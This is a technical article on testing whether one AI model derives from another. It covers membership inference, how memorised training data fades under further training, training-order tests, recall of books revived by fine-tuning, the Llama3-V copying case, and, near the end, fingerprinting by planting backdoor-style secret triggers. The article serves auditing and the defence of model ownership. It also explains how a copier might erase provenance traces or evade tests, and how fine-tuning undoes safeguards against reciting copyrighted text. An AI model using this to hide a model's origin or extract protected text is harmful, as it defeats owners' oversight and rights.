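# Memorised training data as evidence of a model's origin: what survives fine-tuning and what forgetting costs a copier

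## The question and the concepts it needs

Model provenance testing is the attempt to establish whether one machine-learning model derives from another. Usually, a model's owner suspects that a product on the market is the same model, trained a little further and renamed. The copier, if there is one, may also have altered it to hide its origin. Similar behaviour is weak evidence of copying, because companies that train separately on much the same public text end up with models that behave alike. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that independently trained models can resemble each other more closely than actual derivatives do. The owner therefore needs something that a copy would contain and an independent model would not. One candidate is the trace that particular training examples leave in a model, especially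 if the data were private or were used in an order that nobody else would have chosen.

One such dispute arose in March 2026, when the software company Cursor released a coding model, Composer 2, without announcing that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), the company confirmed the origin after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation. The origin could matter to an owner because Kimi's licence, as quoted by a user in the forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, requires products above 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars of monthly revenue to display the model's name. The clue was a model name left visible in a web address. A copier who wanted to hide the origin would have removed it, leaving the owner to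 look for evidence in the model itself.

### How one model comes to derive from another

A neural network turns an input into an output using its weights, a long list of numbers (Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion). To set the weights, a training program feeds the network a batch of examples, measures the error in its outputs, called the loss, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this with each new batch, so later examples change the weights that earlier examples helped set. The desired output is the correct label for an image classifier, and for a language model it is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage of existing text.

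Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a new and usually much smaller dataset, such as a few thousand sample conversations. Continued pretraining aims to add knowledge by using large amounts of general text, as the original training did. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining, mostly on code, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. According to eWeek, a Cursor vice president said publicly that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind the final product. By that figure, the later training used roughly three times as much compute as the original, so a test that works only on lightly fine-tuned copies would miss some commercially important ones.

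A copier can also skip training and combine the weights of two models number by number, which is called merging. The model card of prefeitura-rio's *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, from the city government of Rio de Janeiro, now describes the model as a merge of Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen3.5 with further training on top. It also includes an apology for uploading the merge without that training by mistake. Nex-AGI, the developer of Nex-N2-Pro, had reported that the released weights were about 0.6 times its own plus 0.4 times Qwen's. In *Rio 3.5 Open 397B GGUF*, the developer tarruda repeats these proportions but warns that he or she had not checked them.

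In distillation, the copier trains a new model on the outputs of the old one without copying its weights. *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude* (Rowe, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax of doing this to its Claude models, through more than 16 million exchanges on roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A derived model in the strict sense inherits the original's weights and whatever they retain of the training data. A distilled model can pick up only what passes through the outputs, so evidence about the survival of traces in one case does not carry over to the other.

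### Memorisation as a matter of degree

For provenance testing, memorisation has to mean any detectable effect of a particular training example on a model, from word-for-word recall down to a slight rise in the likelihood the model assigns to that example. This is a much weaker notion than the one in ordinary speech and some research, where memorising a text means being able to recite it.

The standard measure for language models is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a text. The model assigns a probability to each token in the light of the tokens before it, and the log-likelihood adds up their logarithms:

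log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In the sense that matters here, a model can memorise a sentence and still be very unlikely to recite it. Suppose the invented sentence "The ferry to Skarholm leaves at twenty to seven" is ten tokens long. Before training on it, the model gives each token a probability of 5 per cent, so the sentence has a log-likelihood of about −30.0. After training, the probability is 6 per cent per token and the log-likelihood is about −28.1, which makes the whole sentence about six times as probable. But if someone types in the first four tokens and samples the rest from the model, the chance of getting the other six exactly right is only about one in 21 million.

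Kuditipudi and colleagues summarise earlier work finding that a text's likelihood typically jumps after the model first trains on it, then falls gradually back towards the average. The size and speed of that fall determine what evidence an owner can still find.

### From a faint trace to evidence

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. The crudest method classifies an example as training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. For a language model, the loss on a text is its log-likelihood with the sign reversed. But some texts are predictable to any model. A proverb has a low loss whether or not it was in the training set, and the ferry timetable's gain of 1.9 would be hard to detect among the much larger differences between one sentence and the next. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring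 Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, explain that the better attacks therefore calibrate, by comparing the result with those from models that have not trained on the example. A reference model, one known to be independent of the owner's, can provide this comparison. Subtracting its log-likelihood removes much of the effect of the text's own predictability.

Even after calibration, a verdict on a single ordinary example is often little better than a guess, so tests of origin look for stronger evidence. Dataset inference pools weak signals over many examples and compares the training data with held-out data from the same source that were never used in training. A training-order test checks whether the suspect model's likelihoods correlate with the order in which the owner's model was trained on its examples. An owner who plans ahead can instead add planted data to the training set,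 strange enough that a suspect model's recall of them reveals its origin.

Pooled evidence usually yields a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the suspect model were independent of the owner's. At a p-value of 0.01, about one independent model in a hundred would give a result this extreme, so an owner who tests a hundred independent rivals at that level should expect about one false alarm. Courts are prone to mistaking the p-value for the probability that the suspect model is independent. A large p-value doesn't establish independence either, because a copy may have lost its traces or the owner may have tested too few examples. The procedure in *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) therefore returns either a finding of theft or "inconclusive".

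A p-value also depends on a correct account of how an independent model would behave. Kuditipudi and colleagues base theirs on the owner's random shuffling of the training data. If the owner shuffled the data, a model with no connection to that training run can correlate with the shuffled order only by chance, even if it trained on exactly the same texts, and the size of chance correlations can be calculated. A comparison with held-out data lacks this basis unless the owner also chose at random which examples to hold out.

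### Two kinds of forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. They trained a small network on seventeen single-digit sums involving the number one until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on seventeen sums involving two. After a single round of the new sums, the network no longer answered the old ones correctly. In their experiments, this forgetting did not occur when a network learned old and new material together, which suggested that training in sequence was the cause.

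Example forgetting is the fading of detectable traces of individual training examples. Jagielski and colleagues say that a training procedure (A, α, k)-forgets an example if, k training steps after last using it, attack A succeeds on it at a rate no higher than α. With membership inference as the attack and α at 50 per cent, an example counts as forgotten once the attacker does no better than chance. Because the definition depends on the attack, an example forgotten under one attack may still be detectable by a stronger one, or by a test that pools thousands of similar examples. The definition also counts an example as forgotten if it never left a usable trace.

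A model can lose accuracy and memory of its training examples separately, as Jagielski and colleagues point out. It may become less accurate on a whole class of inputs and still carry detectable traces of individual examples from that class. It may also stay accurate on the class because it has learned the general pattern, while the specifics of the training examples have faded. The second outcome is ideal for someone who wants to hide a model's origin, because the copy works as well as before and the owner's test does not detect where it came from. The first is the worst for them, because the copy is damaged and still contains evidence of its source.

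The literature also uses "example forgetting" in another sense. Toneva and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, count a forgetting event each time a network misclassifies a training example that it had earlier classified correctly. They found that 91.7 per cent of the training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 31.3 per cent of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, had no forgetting events in any of five training runs. An "unforgettable" digit may just be an easy one that a network would classify correctly without training on it. These percentages therefore don't measure how long a trace of origin lasts. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) lists both this definition and the attack-based one under the heading of forgetting.

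### What the owner has to work with

The tests an owner can run depend on how much of the suspect model they can inspect. The levels below are listed from most access to least.

| The owner has | What this permits | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect's weights | Direct comparison of the numbers, and every test below | A published model, or disclosure to a court |
| Its token probabilities | Exact log-likelihoods for texts the owner submits | An interface that reports probabilities |
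| Its text answers | Questions of the owner's choosing; probabilities only by estimate | A chat product |
| Text it has already produced | No questions at all | The posts of a social media account |

Access to weights makes some claims about a model's origin checkable. In the case of the Rio merge, anyone with the three weight files can check a claim such as "0.6 of ours plus 0.4 of theirs". For models behind an interface, Maini and colleagues envisaged both parties opening their models to a neutral arbitrator, such as a court. They also designed a version of their test for image classifiers that return only a label.

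The label "black-box" does not reliably show which of these levels a method needs, so an auditor should check the method's stated assumptions before relying on it. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) sorts existing methods by whether they require the model's internals, its logits (the raw scores from which a model computes token probabilities) or only its responses to prompts. The main test of Kuditipudi and colleagues, whose title calls it "blackbox", takes token probabilities as input, though they also show that an owner can estimate these from text answers. *Stemma* (2026), which identifies related models from their responses, uses the word to mean that the suspect returns only text. *Stemma* also assumes that nobody has modified the suspect or its interface to detect the test's queries, filter them or change the answers. This assumption is reasonable if the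 copier is a careless reseller, but much less so if the copier expects a lawsuit.

Besides access to the suspect model, the owner needs to have kept the right records, which may be the training examples themselves, a held-out set or a log of the training order. The owner must also be willing to show some of these records to whoever judges the result.

### The claim under test

Maini and colleagues proposed dataset inference in 2021 as a defence against model theft. In their discussion section, they conceded that a copier could fine-tune the stolen model on a different dataset to conceal it, which would make the model more different and their test less likely to succeed. But they held that the evidence "gracefully degrades", so a copier who wants more concealment has to spend more. They also wrote that concealment "is not an easy task, because of accuracy degradation and catastrophic forgetting".

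This was an argument, not an experimental result. The experiments did include fine-tuned copies, and the test flagged them, but the copier trained for only five passes over images chosen to resemble the originals. The discussion concerns a copier who switches to other data and keeps training until the evidence is gone, which the experiments did not cover.

The argument also links the two kinds of forgetting without showing that they occur together. Example forgetting removes the owner's evidence, while the claimed harm to the copier is lost accuracy and catastrophic forgetting. The claim holds only if further training has seriously damaged the copy by the time it erases the traces, which the definitions neither imply nor rule out. The damage must also affect abilities the copier values. A company that sells a coding assistant may not care that its copy has become worse at translating poetry.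 If the valued abilities survive, the copier still pays for the extra training, but that cost deters copying only when it comes close to the cost of building a model honestly. Testing the claim therefore requires training a copy until the owner's test fails, then recording what the copy can still do and how much the training cost.

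## How much of its training data a model retains after further training

A copier who trains a stolen model further to hide its origin is relying on the model to forget its earlier training examples. Whether this works depends on how fast the traces fade and whether text that the model no longer reproduces is also gone from its weights. Forgetting is hard to measure on ordinary training data, because nobody knows what the model would have done with a given text if it had never trained on it. Researchers have therefore measured forgetting on examples they added to the training data themselves.

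### Adding examples and watching them fade

Jagielski and colleagues trained two models on the same data, but gave one of them a small set of extra examples. They then continued training both models on the ordinary data alone. At intervals, they checked whether a membership test could still identify the model that had received the extra examples.

They added the extra examples in two ways. One was a single burst partway through training, which imitates a document that appears once in a huge web crawl. The other was to keep the examples in the training set for many passes and then remove them, which is closer to fine-tuning, where the new training never returns to the original data. In their tests on photographs, forgetting was about as fast with both methods when the model had trained on each extra example equally often.

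For speech and language models, the extras were canaries, which are random strings of words or tokens that no other training text would make more likely. The researchers scored each canary by its exposure:

exposure(s) = log₂ |S| − log₂ rank(s)

Here S is the set of candidates from which they drew the canary s at random, and |S| is its size. To find the rank, they take the model's loss on each candidate, subtract the average loss of reference models that never trained on the canaries, and sort the candidates from lowest to highest. With 1,024 candidates, a canary ranked first has an exposure of 10, and one ranked 512th has an exposure of 1. Each unit of exposure lost doubles the number of guesses needed to find the canary. A canary that the model never trained on is equally likely to land in either half of the list, so chance alone would give an exposure of about 1.

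### How fast the early models forgot

The speech model learned to transcribe recordings of people reading aloud. Its canaries were random sequences of seven or ten words, spoken by a synthetic voice, with up to 20 copies of each in the training set. After 50,000 training steps the researchers took them out. For the canaries with 20 copies, exposure then fell as follows:

| Steps since removal | Exposure | Place among the candidates |
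|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | Top 1 in 16,000 |
| 10,000 | 5.6 | Top 1 in 50 |
| 50,000 | About 2 | Top 1 in 4 |

Exposure fell in the first 10,000 steps, making the canaries about 330 times harder to guess. After 50,000 steps, it was slightly above the level for canaries the model had never trained on.

At that point a single canary is nearly useless as evidence, but a large set might still be useful. Suppose 150 of an owner's 300 canaries rank in the top quarter of their lists. About 75 would rank there by chance, so 150 is far too many to be luck.

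The language models forgot faster. The researchers trained these 110-million-parameter models for a single pass over a large collection of web text, with one batch of canaries made of random tokens. Even canaries repeated many times in that batch reached an exposure of only about 2, and all of them were back at chance within 10,000 steps. This is weak evidence about the models now in dispute between companies, because these small models had barely memorised the canaries to begin with and Kimi K2.5 has roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

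The image model retained its extras for longer. The researchers trained it on a batch of extra photographs ten times in a row, then continued with the ordinary training set. After ten passes over that set, or roughly 50,000 steps, about 65 per cent of the photographs that the test flagged as extras were from that batch. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

### What slows forgetting

Repetition had one of the largest effects. When the image model had trained on photographs ten times, the test's precision (the share of flagged photographs that really were extras) took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70 per cent. When it had trained on them once, precision was already below 70 per cent after 200 steps.

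Models also forgot unusual photographs, those that were difficult for a fully trained model, more slowly than easy ones. This fits the idea that a model handles an easy photograph using general patterns it would have learned without that photograph, so the photograph itself has little effect on the model.

A third influence is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. It is usually lowered as training proceeds. In the image experiments, it fell to a tenth of its value after 60 passes over the data. The model forgot photographs added just before the cut much more slowly than others, because later batches moved the weights only a tenth as far as the batches containing those photographs had. It forgot photographs added just after the cut unusually fast, and the rate of forgetting took about two passes to return to normal. Jagielski and colleagues attribute this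 to instability following the cut.

When the learning rate stayed constant, its level made little difference to forgetting. Forgetting seems to depend on how the learning rate in use when the model learned an example compares with the rate in later training. If a copier fine-tunes at a much lower rate than the original training, each step will therefore probably remove little memorised data. A higher rate may remove more, but it risks damaging the model's abilities.

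Model size affected retention less than the researchers expected. Only the largest of their four image networks retained difficult photographs noticeably longer, and they suspected that even the smallest was big enough to memorise a good deal.

These experiments also show that accuracy is a bad measure of whether a trace has gone. The model's accuracy on the photographs used ten times stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, as if it had forgotten them completely, but the membership test still had a precision of 70 per cent on them.

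### What a record of the training order is worth

In one experiment, traces of the training examples hardly faded. Jagielski and colleagues trained a small model on pictures of clothing in a fixed order, and gave the tester the full training set and that order. The tester could rerun the training with and without a given example and check which result matched the real model. After 95 passes over the data, this test identified examples from the fifth pass with 97 per cent accuracy. The researchers attributed the remaining errors to small, unpredictable differences in how graphics chips do arithmetic.

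They explain the result with a much simpler model, one that only estimates the average of its data. Each training step moves the estimate θ part of the way towards the next example x:

θ_new = (1 − 2η) θ_old + 2η x

where η is the learning rate. Now run the training twice, with x at some step in one run and x′ at the same step in the other, and everything else identical. After k further steps, the two estimates differ by

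2η (1 − 2η)ᵏ (x − x′)

With η at 0.1, the gap starts at a fifth of the difference between x and x′ and shrinks to about a fiftieth of that difference after ten steps. It never reaches zero, so a tester who knows all the other examples and their order can calculate both endpoints exactly and tell the two runs apart, however small the gap. A tester who doesn't know the later examples soon can't distinguish the gap from the random movements those examples cause. For that case, the researchers prove an upper limit on how distinguishable the two runs are, which shrinks in proportion to 1/k. The limit is higher for examples far from the average, which is consistent with the slow fading of unusual photographs.

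A model can therefore seem to have forgotten more than it has because the tester lacks information about its training. An owner who logged which examples went into each batch has information that outsiders lack. Rerunning the training still won't expose a copier who has altered the model, because the owner can reproduce the model exactly only up to the moment of copying and doesn't know what data the copier used afterwards. But a training-order test requires only the order of the original examples, which the owner can get from the batch log or recreate from the random seed and the code. Keeping this record costs almost nothing, and an owner who loses it may be unable to replace it.

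### The shape of the decline in larger language models

A training-order test can work only if large language models still respond differently to older and newer training data long after training on it. Most of the relevant research uses the open models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released in *Pythia* for studying how models change during training. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The release includes the training data, 154 checkpoints (saved versions) of each model, and a tool that reconstructs the exact contents of each training batch.

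Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used these checkpoints to estimate how much training on a batch raised its log-likelihood and how long the gain lasted. If g is the step at which the model trained on the batch and c is a later checkpoint, they define memorisation as

τ(g, c) = average log-likelihood at c − what it would have been at c without training on the batch

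Nobody can observe the last term, so they estimate it with difference-in-differences, a method from economics. They measure how much the log-likelihood of the batch changed between the step before g and checkpoint c, and subtract the change for held-out texts over the same period. Suppose the log-likelihood per token rises from −3.00 to −2.90 for the batch and from −3.02 to −2.95 for the held-out texts. Subtracting the held-out gain of 0.07 from the batch's gain of 0.10 leaves 0.03 as the effect of training on that batch. The method assumes that both would have improved by the same amount had the model not trained on the batch. It estimates the average effect over a batch and gives no figure for an individual text.

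The full set of these values, for every batch and every checkpoint, is the model's memorisation profile. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, memorisation of a batch from around step 60,000 jumps sharply, then falls to between a quarter and a third of its peak. It stays near that level until training ends, about 80,000 steps later. Lesci and colleagues found that memorisation is stronger and lasts longer in larger models, and that it depends on the learning rate and on the batch's position in the training order. These trends were stable enough across model sizes that memorisation in larger models could be predicted from smaller ones. An owner could therefore estimate how well traces would last in a large model by experimenting on a smaller one from the same family.

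The Pythia checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart, too far to show the jump in detail. Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, shows it in a loss curve for OLMo-2 7B, another open model. After a single exposure, the loss on the text fell from about 2.74 to 2.48. It reached its lowest point about 25 steps later. Earlier work attributes this delay to momentum in the training algorithm, which spreads each batch's effect over later steps. The loss then rose, but 200 steps after the exposure it was still between 2.50 and 2.55, while the loss of a model that had not trained on the text stayed near 2.74.

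Potts co-wrote Kuditipudi and colleagues' paper on training-order tests, and the essay includes a chart that the team left out of the paper. The chart plots the loss at a series of checkpoints on five batches, from steps 5,000, 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of one training run. Loss falls on all five as the model improves in general, but at every checkpoint, among the batches already used, the newer ones have lower loss. At step 80,000, loss is lowest on the batch from step 75,000, followed by those from 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000, and highest on the batch from step 100,000, which the model has yet to train on. By step 140,000 all five are in order. The batches from steps 5,000 and 25,000 can still be told apart more than 100,000 steps after the model last used either.

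Five batches would fall into perfect order by chance once in 120 tries, so the final ranking alone is only moderately strong evidence. A comparison with a model that had trained on its data in a different order strengthens the evidence considerably. In that model, the loss curves for the same five batches overlapped, which rules out the possibility that the later batches simply contained easier text.

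These curves come from within a single training run, so they show how more training on similar text affects traces of earlier training data, but a copier may use quite different text. Potts reports that the order effect also survived fine-tuning and merging.

### Why an earlier study missed the effect

In 2023, Biderman and colleagues tested whether training order affected memorisation in the Pythia models and found no effect. Memorised sequences were no more common among texts from late in training than among those from early on, and were scattered as if at random, as in a Poisson process. According to Potts, the result discouraged at least one of the people who later developed the training-order test.

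The likely reason is how the study measured memorisation. It used the first 64 tokens of each training sequence and counted a sequence as memorised only if the model reproduced it word for word. This count treats a near miss the same as a complete failure. If recent training makes a text 5 per cent more probable, the count changes only for the few texts that the model could already almost reproduce perfectly. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the order effect is stronger in the openings of texts, which contradicts Potts's first explanation, that the study's use of openings was to blame because the first 64 tokens of a document are often stock phrases.

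Repetition may have blurred the result further. A model rarely learns to recite a text that appears only once in its training data, so many recited texts will have appeared several times at different points in training and have no single place in the order.

Biderman, who led the Pythia study, now accepts that models memorise later data more. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team originally expected this, that its first experiments suggested otherwise, and that later work with better methods confirmed it. The paper adds that recency and repetition are not the whole explanation. Models seem to absorb text most readily when they are 10 to 20 per cent of the way through training, perhaps because by then they have learned enough language to store it and still have spare capacity. A batch from that period may therefore be memorised better than a somewhat newer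 one. This makes the order effect less regular, but it doesn't create a false resemblance between unrelated models.

The same paper cites a finding that membership tests on individual texts in the Pythia models barely beat guessing. This is compatible with a clear order effect, because pooling many texts reveals traces too faint to detect in one. For example, if training on a text raises its log-likelihood by 0.02 per token, but that figure typically varies by 0.5 between texts, the increase can't be detected in a single text. Averaging over 10,000 texts reduces the random variation to 0.005, which makes an increase of 0.02 easy to detect. An owner of a large language model should expect the evidence to appear across many texts rather than in individual ones.

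### Recall that fine-tuning hides

Word-for-word recall is a rarer and more striking trace, and it seems easy to remove. Companies fine-tune their models to follow instructions before release, partly to stop them reciting training data, and most models recite very little afterwards. A tester might still recover the text if fine-tuning only suppressed the recitation, but if it erased the text, a copier could remove this evidence from a stolen model just as easily.

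The usual experiment is to fine-tune the model again and see whether recall returns. If the new training data include the passage, the model may learn it from those data, so its recall afterwards is not evidence about its past. To show that fine-tuning revived a memory, the experimenter has to keep the passage out of the fine-tuning data and check that recall does not also rise for texts the model was never trained on.

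In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) tested how well the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 recalled nine books, using the versions Meta publishes from before and after instruction tuning. They gave each version 500 tokens from a book and compared its next 30 tokens with the book's. The version without instruction tuning reproduced *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* almost perfectly and did fairly well on four of the eight other books. The instruction-tuned version scored close to noise on all nine. The team then fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version on 500 or 1,000 passages from 43 other books, with an instruction describing the assistant as having an incredible memory. Recall returned for the same five books, and reached about 90 per cent for *Alice*.

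Recall of the other four books did not change. Two of them had joined Project Gutenberg, the online library that supplied the texts, after Meta stopped collecting data, so the model had probably never trained on them. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning was not reteaching the books, although those two were also obscure, and models recall obscure books poorly anyway. The same fine-tuning did not improve recall in the version without instruction tuning, where recall had never been suppressed. It also significantly changed only a tiny fraction of the weights, mostly in the lower layers.

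Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, got similar results without prompting the model with any of the book's text. They fine-tuned models on Haruki Murakami's novels to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave them summaries of books by other authors. They measured the share of a book's words that fell inside a matching run of at least five words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, this share was 92.0 per cent before instruction tuning and between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent afterwards. Fine-tuning on Murakami then raised it to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent.

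The score is generous because it counts short runs of matching words. Across the three commercial models in the main experiment, about three-quarters of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 per cent were in runs of more than 50. But the models reproduced some books in much longer stretches. In the output of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, runs of more than 50 words covered 68.9 per cent of *Coraline*.

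The results depended on the fine-tuning data. Novels by Virginia Woolf worked about as well as Murakami's. Machine-written stories in the same format, tested on only one target book, *The Handmaid's Tale*, produced only a slight gain and almost no long runs, so learning to expand a summary was not enough. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning data must resemble what the model read in its original training, and that such data restore its access to text it already holds.

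These results mean that ordinary instruction tuning does little to hide a copied model's origin. A tester may not need the weights to undo its effect, because Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two of their three commercial models through the services that OpenAI and Google sell to customers.

The three commercial models came from different companies, yet they reproduced much the same words of the same books. The correlation between their scores on each book was at least 0.90. Agreement between models on individual words was 90 to 97 per cent of the agreement between repeated runs of the same model. If a suspect model recites *Twilight*, both it and its competitors have probably trained on the book. Revived recall can therefore point to a particular owner only if others did not have the text.

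### Longer training and deliberate editing

Instruction tuning is brief, and a copier might train the model for much longer. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared Comma, an open model trained on 2 trillion tokens of mostly English text, with a Danish model based on it. Other developers had made the Danish model by continuing Comma's pretraining on a further 30 billion tokens. The researchers prompted both models with the first 50 tokens of documents from Comma's training data and searched all of that data for matches to the output. A run of at least 50 tokens from the data appeared in 13.6 per cent of Comma's outputs and 11.4 per cent of the Danish model's.

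This was a mild test. The extra training was 1.5 per cent of the original amount, a far smaller share than for Composer 2, and a third of it was original data, which would have reinforced some of what the model had memorised. The long matches were also mostly software licences, code and other text that appears many times on the web. Repetition helps such text survive further training, but also makes it useless for identifying an owner, because any large model may have learned it.

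The result depended heavily on how the researchers prompted the model. With no prompt, the Danish model mostly wrote Danish, and only 1.9 per cent of its outputs contained a long run from the original data. Prompting it with a single common English word raised this to 6.5 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent for Comma. An examiner who tested the model only without a prompt would have concluded that most of the memorised English text was gone.

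Some copiers may try to remove a particular memory by editing the weights. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, made such an edit to a toy language model with about 800,000 parameters that had learned to recite one secret. After the edit, the model almost never produced the secret, but a single training step on the secret brought it back.

Recovering the secret after one training step is weak evidence that anything had survived, because the step used the secret itself and may have retaught it. A model that had never trained on the secret would settle the matter, but the results do not include one. They list the unedited model as needing two steps even though it could already recite the secret, so a difference of one step means little. When Rupa and Andy instead trained the edited model for 50 steps on ordinary text from the same source, the secret did not return, and its probability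 stayed below 0.3 per cent. The method that revived memorised books in very large models did not work here, although a toy model with one artificial secret may behave differently.

Better evidence comes from inside the network. A version of the toy model that had stored nine secrets was trained to imitate a second network that had never stored them. Its recall fell almost to zero, but its internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, still differed from those of the second network. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads these activations, could distinguish the openings of the nine secrets from similar openings with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 66 per cent at best in the second network.

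The authors are cautious about extending this to real models because, in the smallest Pythia model, a probe that recognised naturally memorised text performed at chance on a sentence they had added by fine-tuning. Memories that researchers insert quickly may differ from those a model forms during its original training, and the same doubt applies to some extent to canaries.

An auditor who wants to use recall revived by fine-tuning as evidence should put an independent model through the same fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data must exclude the passages in question and any close copies, and the test should include some passages that neither model could have trained on. If the independent model's recall rises just as much, either the fine-tuning taught both models the text or both had already trained on it, and the result is not evidence for or against copying.

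## Testing with unpublished or planted data

The simplest test of origin needs only the suspect model's answers, not its weights or token probabilities. The owner asks the suspect model, the owner's model and a few independent models the same questions about material that only the owner's model could have learned, then compares their answers, including the mistakes. The material can be data that the owner collected and never published, or data that the owner planted in its own model for this test.

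### The Llama3-V case

On 29 May 2024, two Stanford undergraduates and a third developer announced Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. According to the technology news site TechNode, they claimed they could train a model better than OpenAI's GPT-4V for only $500. Users soon noticed a resemblance to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 (MiniCPM), an open model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. A user called pzc163 pointed out on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that the two projects had the same structure and nearly the same code, with some variables renamed. They also had the same tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, including special tokens that the MiniCPM team had created.

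The MiniCPM team replied that Llama3-V's weights ran correctly on MiniCPM's code once the parameters were renamed to match. Both models were built on Meta's Llama 3, so some similarity was to be expected. Better evidence came from an ability the team had not yet announced, reading the Tsinghua bamboo characters. These characters are a rare form of ancient Chinese writing, found on bamboo slips from the Warring States period (475–221 BC). The team had spent months scanning the slips and labelling each character by hand, and had not published the images.

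The team showed 1,000 of these images to MiniCPM, Llama3-V and several other models built on Llama 3. MiniCPM and Llama3-V gave the same answer on 87 per cent of them. No other pair of models gave the same answer on any image. MiniCPM made 194 errors and Llama3-V made 236, and both models were wrong on the same 182 images.

At least one of the two models was wrong on 194 + 236 − 182 = 248 images, so both were right on the other 752.

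| | MiniCPM right | MiniCPM wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-V right | 752 | 12 |
| Llama3-V wrong | 54 | 182 |

The models agreed on about 870 images. Both read 752 of these correctly, so the other 118 or so must be identical wrong answers. They gave different wrong answers on about 64 more images, and only one model was right on the remaining 66. The team's wording leaves some doubt about whether the 182 are all the images that both models misread or only those where they gave the same wrong answer, but the second reading would mean the models agreed on 93 per cent of the images instead of 87.

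### Why identical mistakes weigh more

The 752 shared correct answers are weak evidence of copying on their own, because any two models that can read the script will agree wherever both are right. They matter here because the images were unpublished. The other models matched MiniCPM on none of the images, so they must have failed on all 806 that it read correctly. The ability to read the script therefore did not come from Llama 3.

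The overlap between the models' errors is weaker evidence of copying than it seems. It is about four times what would be expected if the errors were independent, which is 1,000 × 0.236 × 0.194 ≈ 46 images. But a faded or damaged character is hard for any model, so two honestly trained models would also tend to fail on the same images.

Difficulty doesn't explain identical wrong answers nearly as well. An image has one correct reading and many incorrect ones, so two models that can't read a character have no particular reason to choose the same incorrect one. Suppose each of the 182 characters had five equally likely wrong readings. Two independent models would then choose the same one about 36 times, and the chance of them matching 118 times would be negligible.

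Identical mistakes also help rule out a data leak. If Llama3-V's developers had obtained the images and trained their own model on them, it could have read the script without copied weights. Its mistakes would probably have differed from MiniCPM's, though some would still match, because both models would have learned any errors in the labels and some characters are easier to confuse than others. The MiniCPM team could have measured this overlap by training a second model on the same images from a different starting point and counting how often its mistakes matched MiniCPM's. The models used for comparison couldn't read the script at all, so they can't be used to estimate how often two models that can read it make the same mistake.

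Matching mistakes also cannot distinguish copied weights from distillation, since a model trained on MiniCPM's answers would learn its errors too. As evidence of copied weights, the team ran Llama3-V on the team's own code and tested a version of MiniCPM with noise added according to a user's instructions, which gave nearly the same results as Llama3-V. The table is consistent with added noise, because Llama3-V failed on 54 images that MiniCPM read correctly, while the reverse happened on only 12. The team also found identical errors in a second unannounced feature, which involved operating websites.

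All these figures come from the owner. After the developers took down Llama3-V's page, the MiniCPM team put a copy of the weights online, but the images were still unpublished, so outsiders could not repeat the character test on their own. The dispute ended before any neutral party had to judge it. The South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project* reports that the two students first conceded that their architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's. On 3 June they apologised and, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024), admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers. They withdrew the model and, in the statement that TechNode quotes, wrote that the third developer had written the code and that they had failed to check its originality. They neither disputed nor confirmed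 the test results.

Llama3-V seems to have been an almost unaltered copy, so the case does not show how long such evidence lasts under further training. A copier might also lose little by giving up the model's ability to read bamboo characters. Because this is a skill, losing it would be a small case of catastrophic forgetting, but few customers of a general image model would notice.

### Planting a trigger and an answer

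An owner without a private collection can plant data to serve the same purpose before releasing a model. This may be worthwhile even if the suspect model's weights are public, because a simple measure of the distance between two models' weights can mislead. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a distance of 189 between Meta's LLaMA 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model derived from it, but 145 between LLaMA 2 and Amber, which shares only its architecture.

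The same paper proposes a method based on backdoors, which attackers use to make a model misbehave when a secret phrase appears in its input. Here the secret phrase produces a harmless answer that identifies the owner:

1. The owner creates ten secret keys. Each is a jumble drawn from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". All ten have the same answer, the Japanese word for hedgehog.
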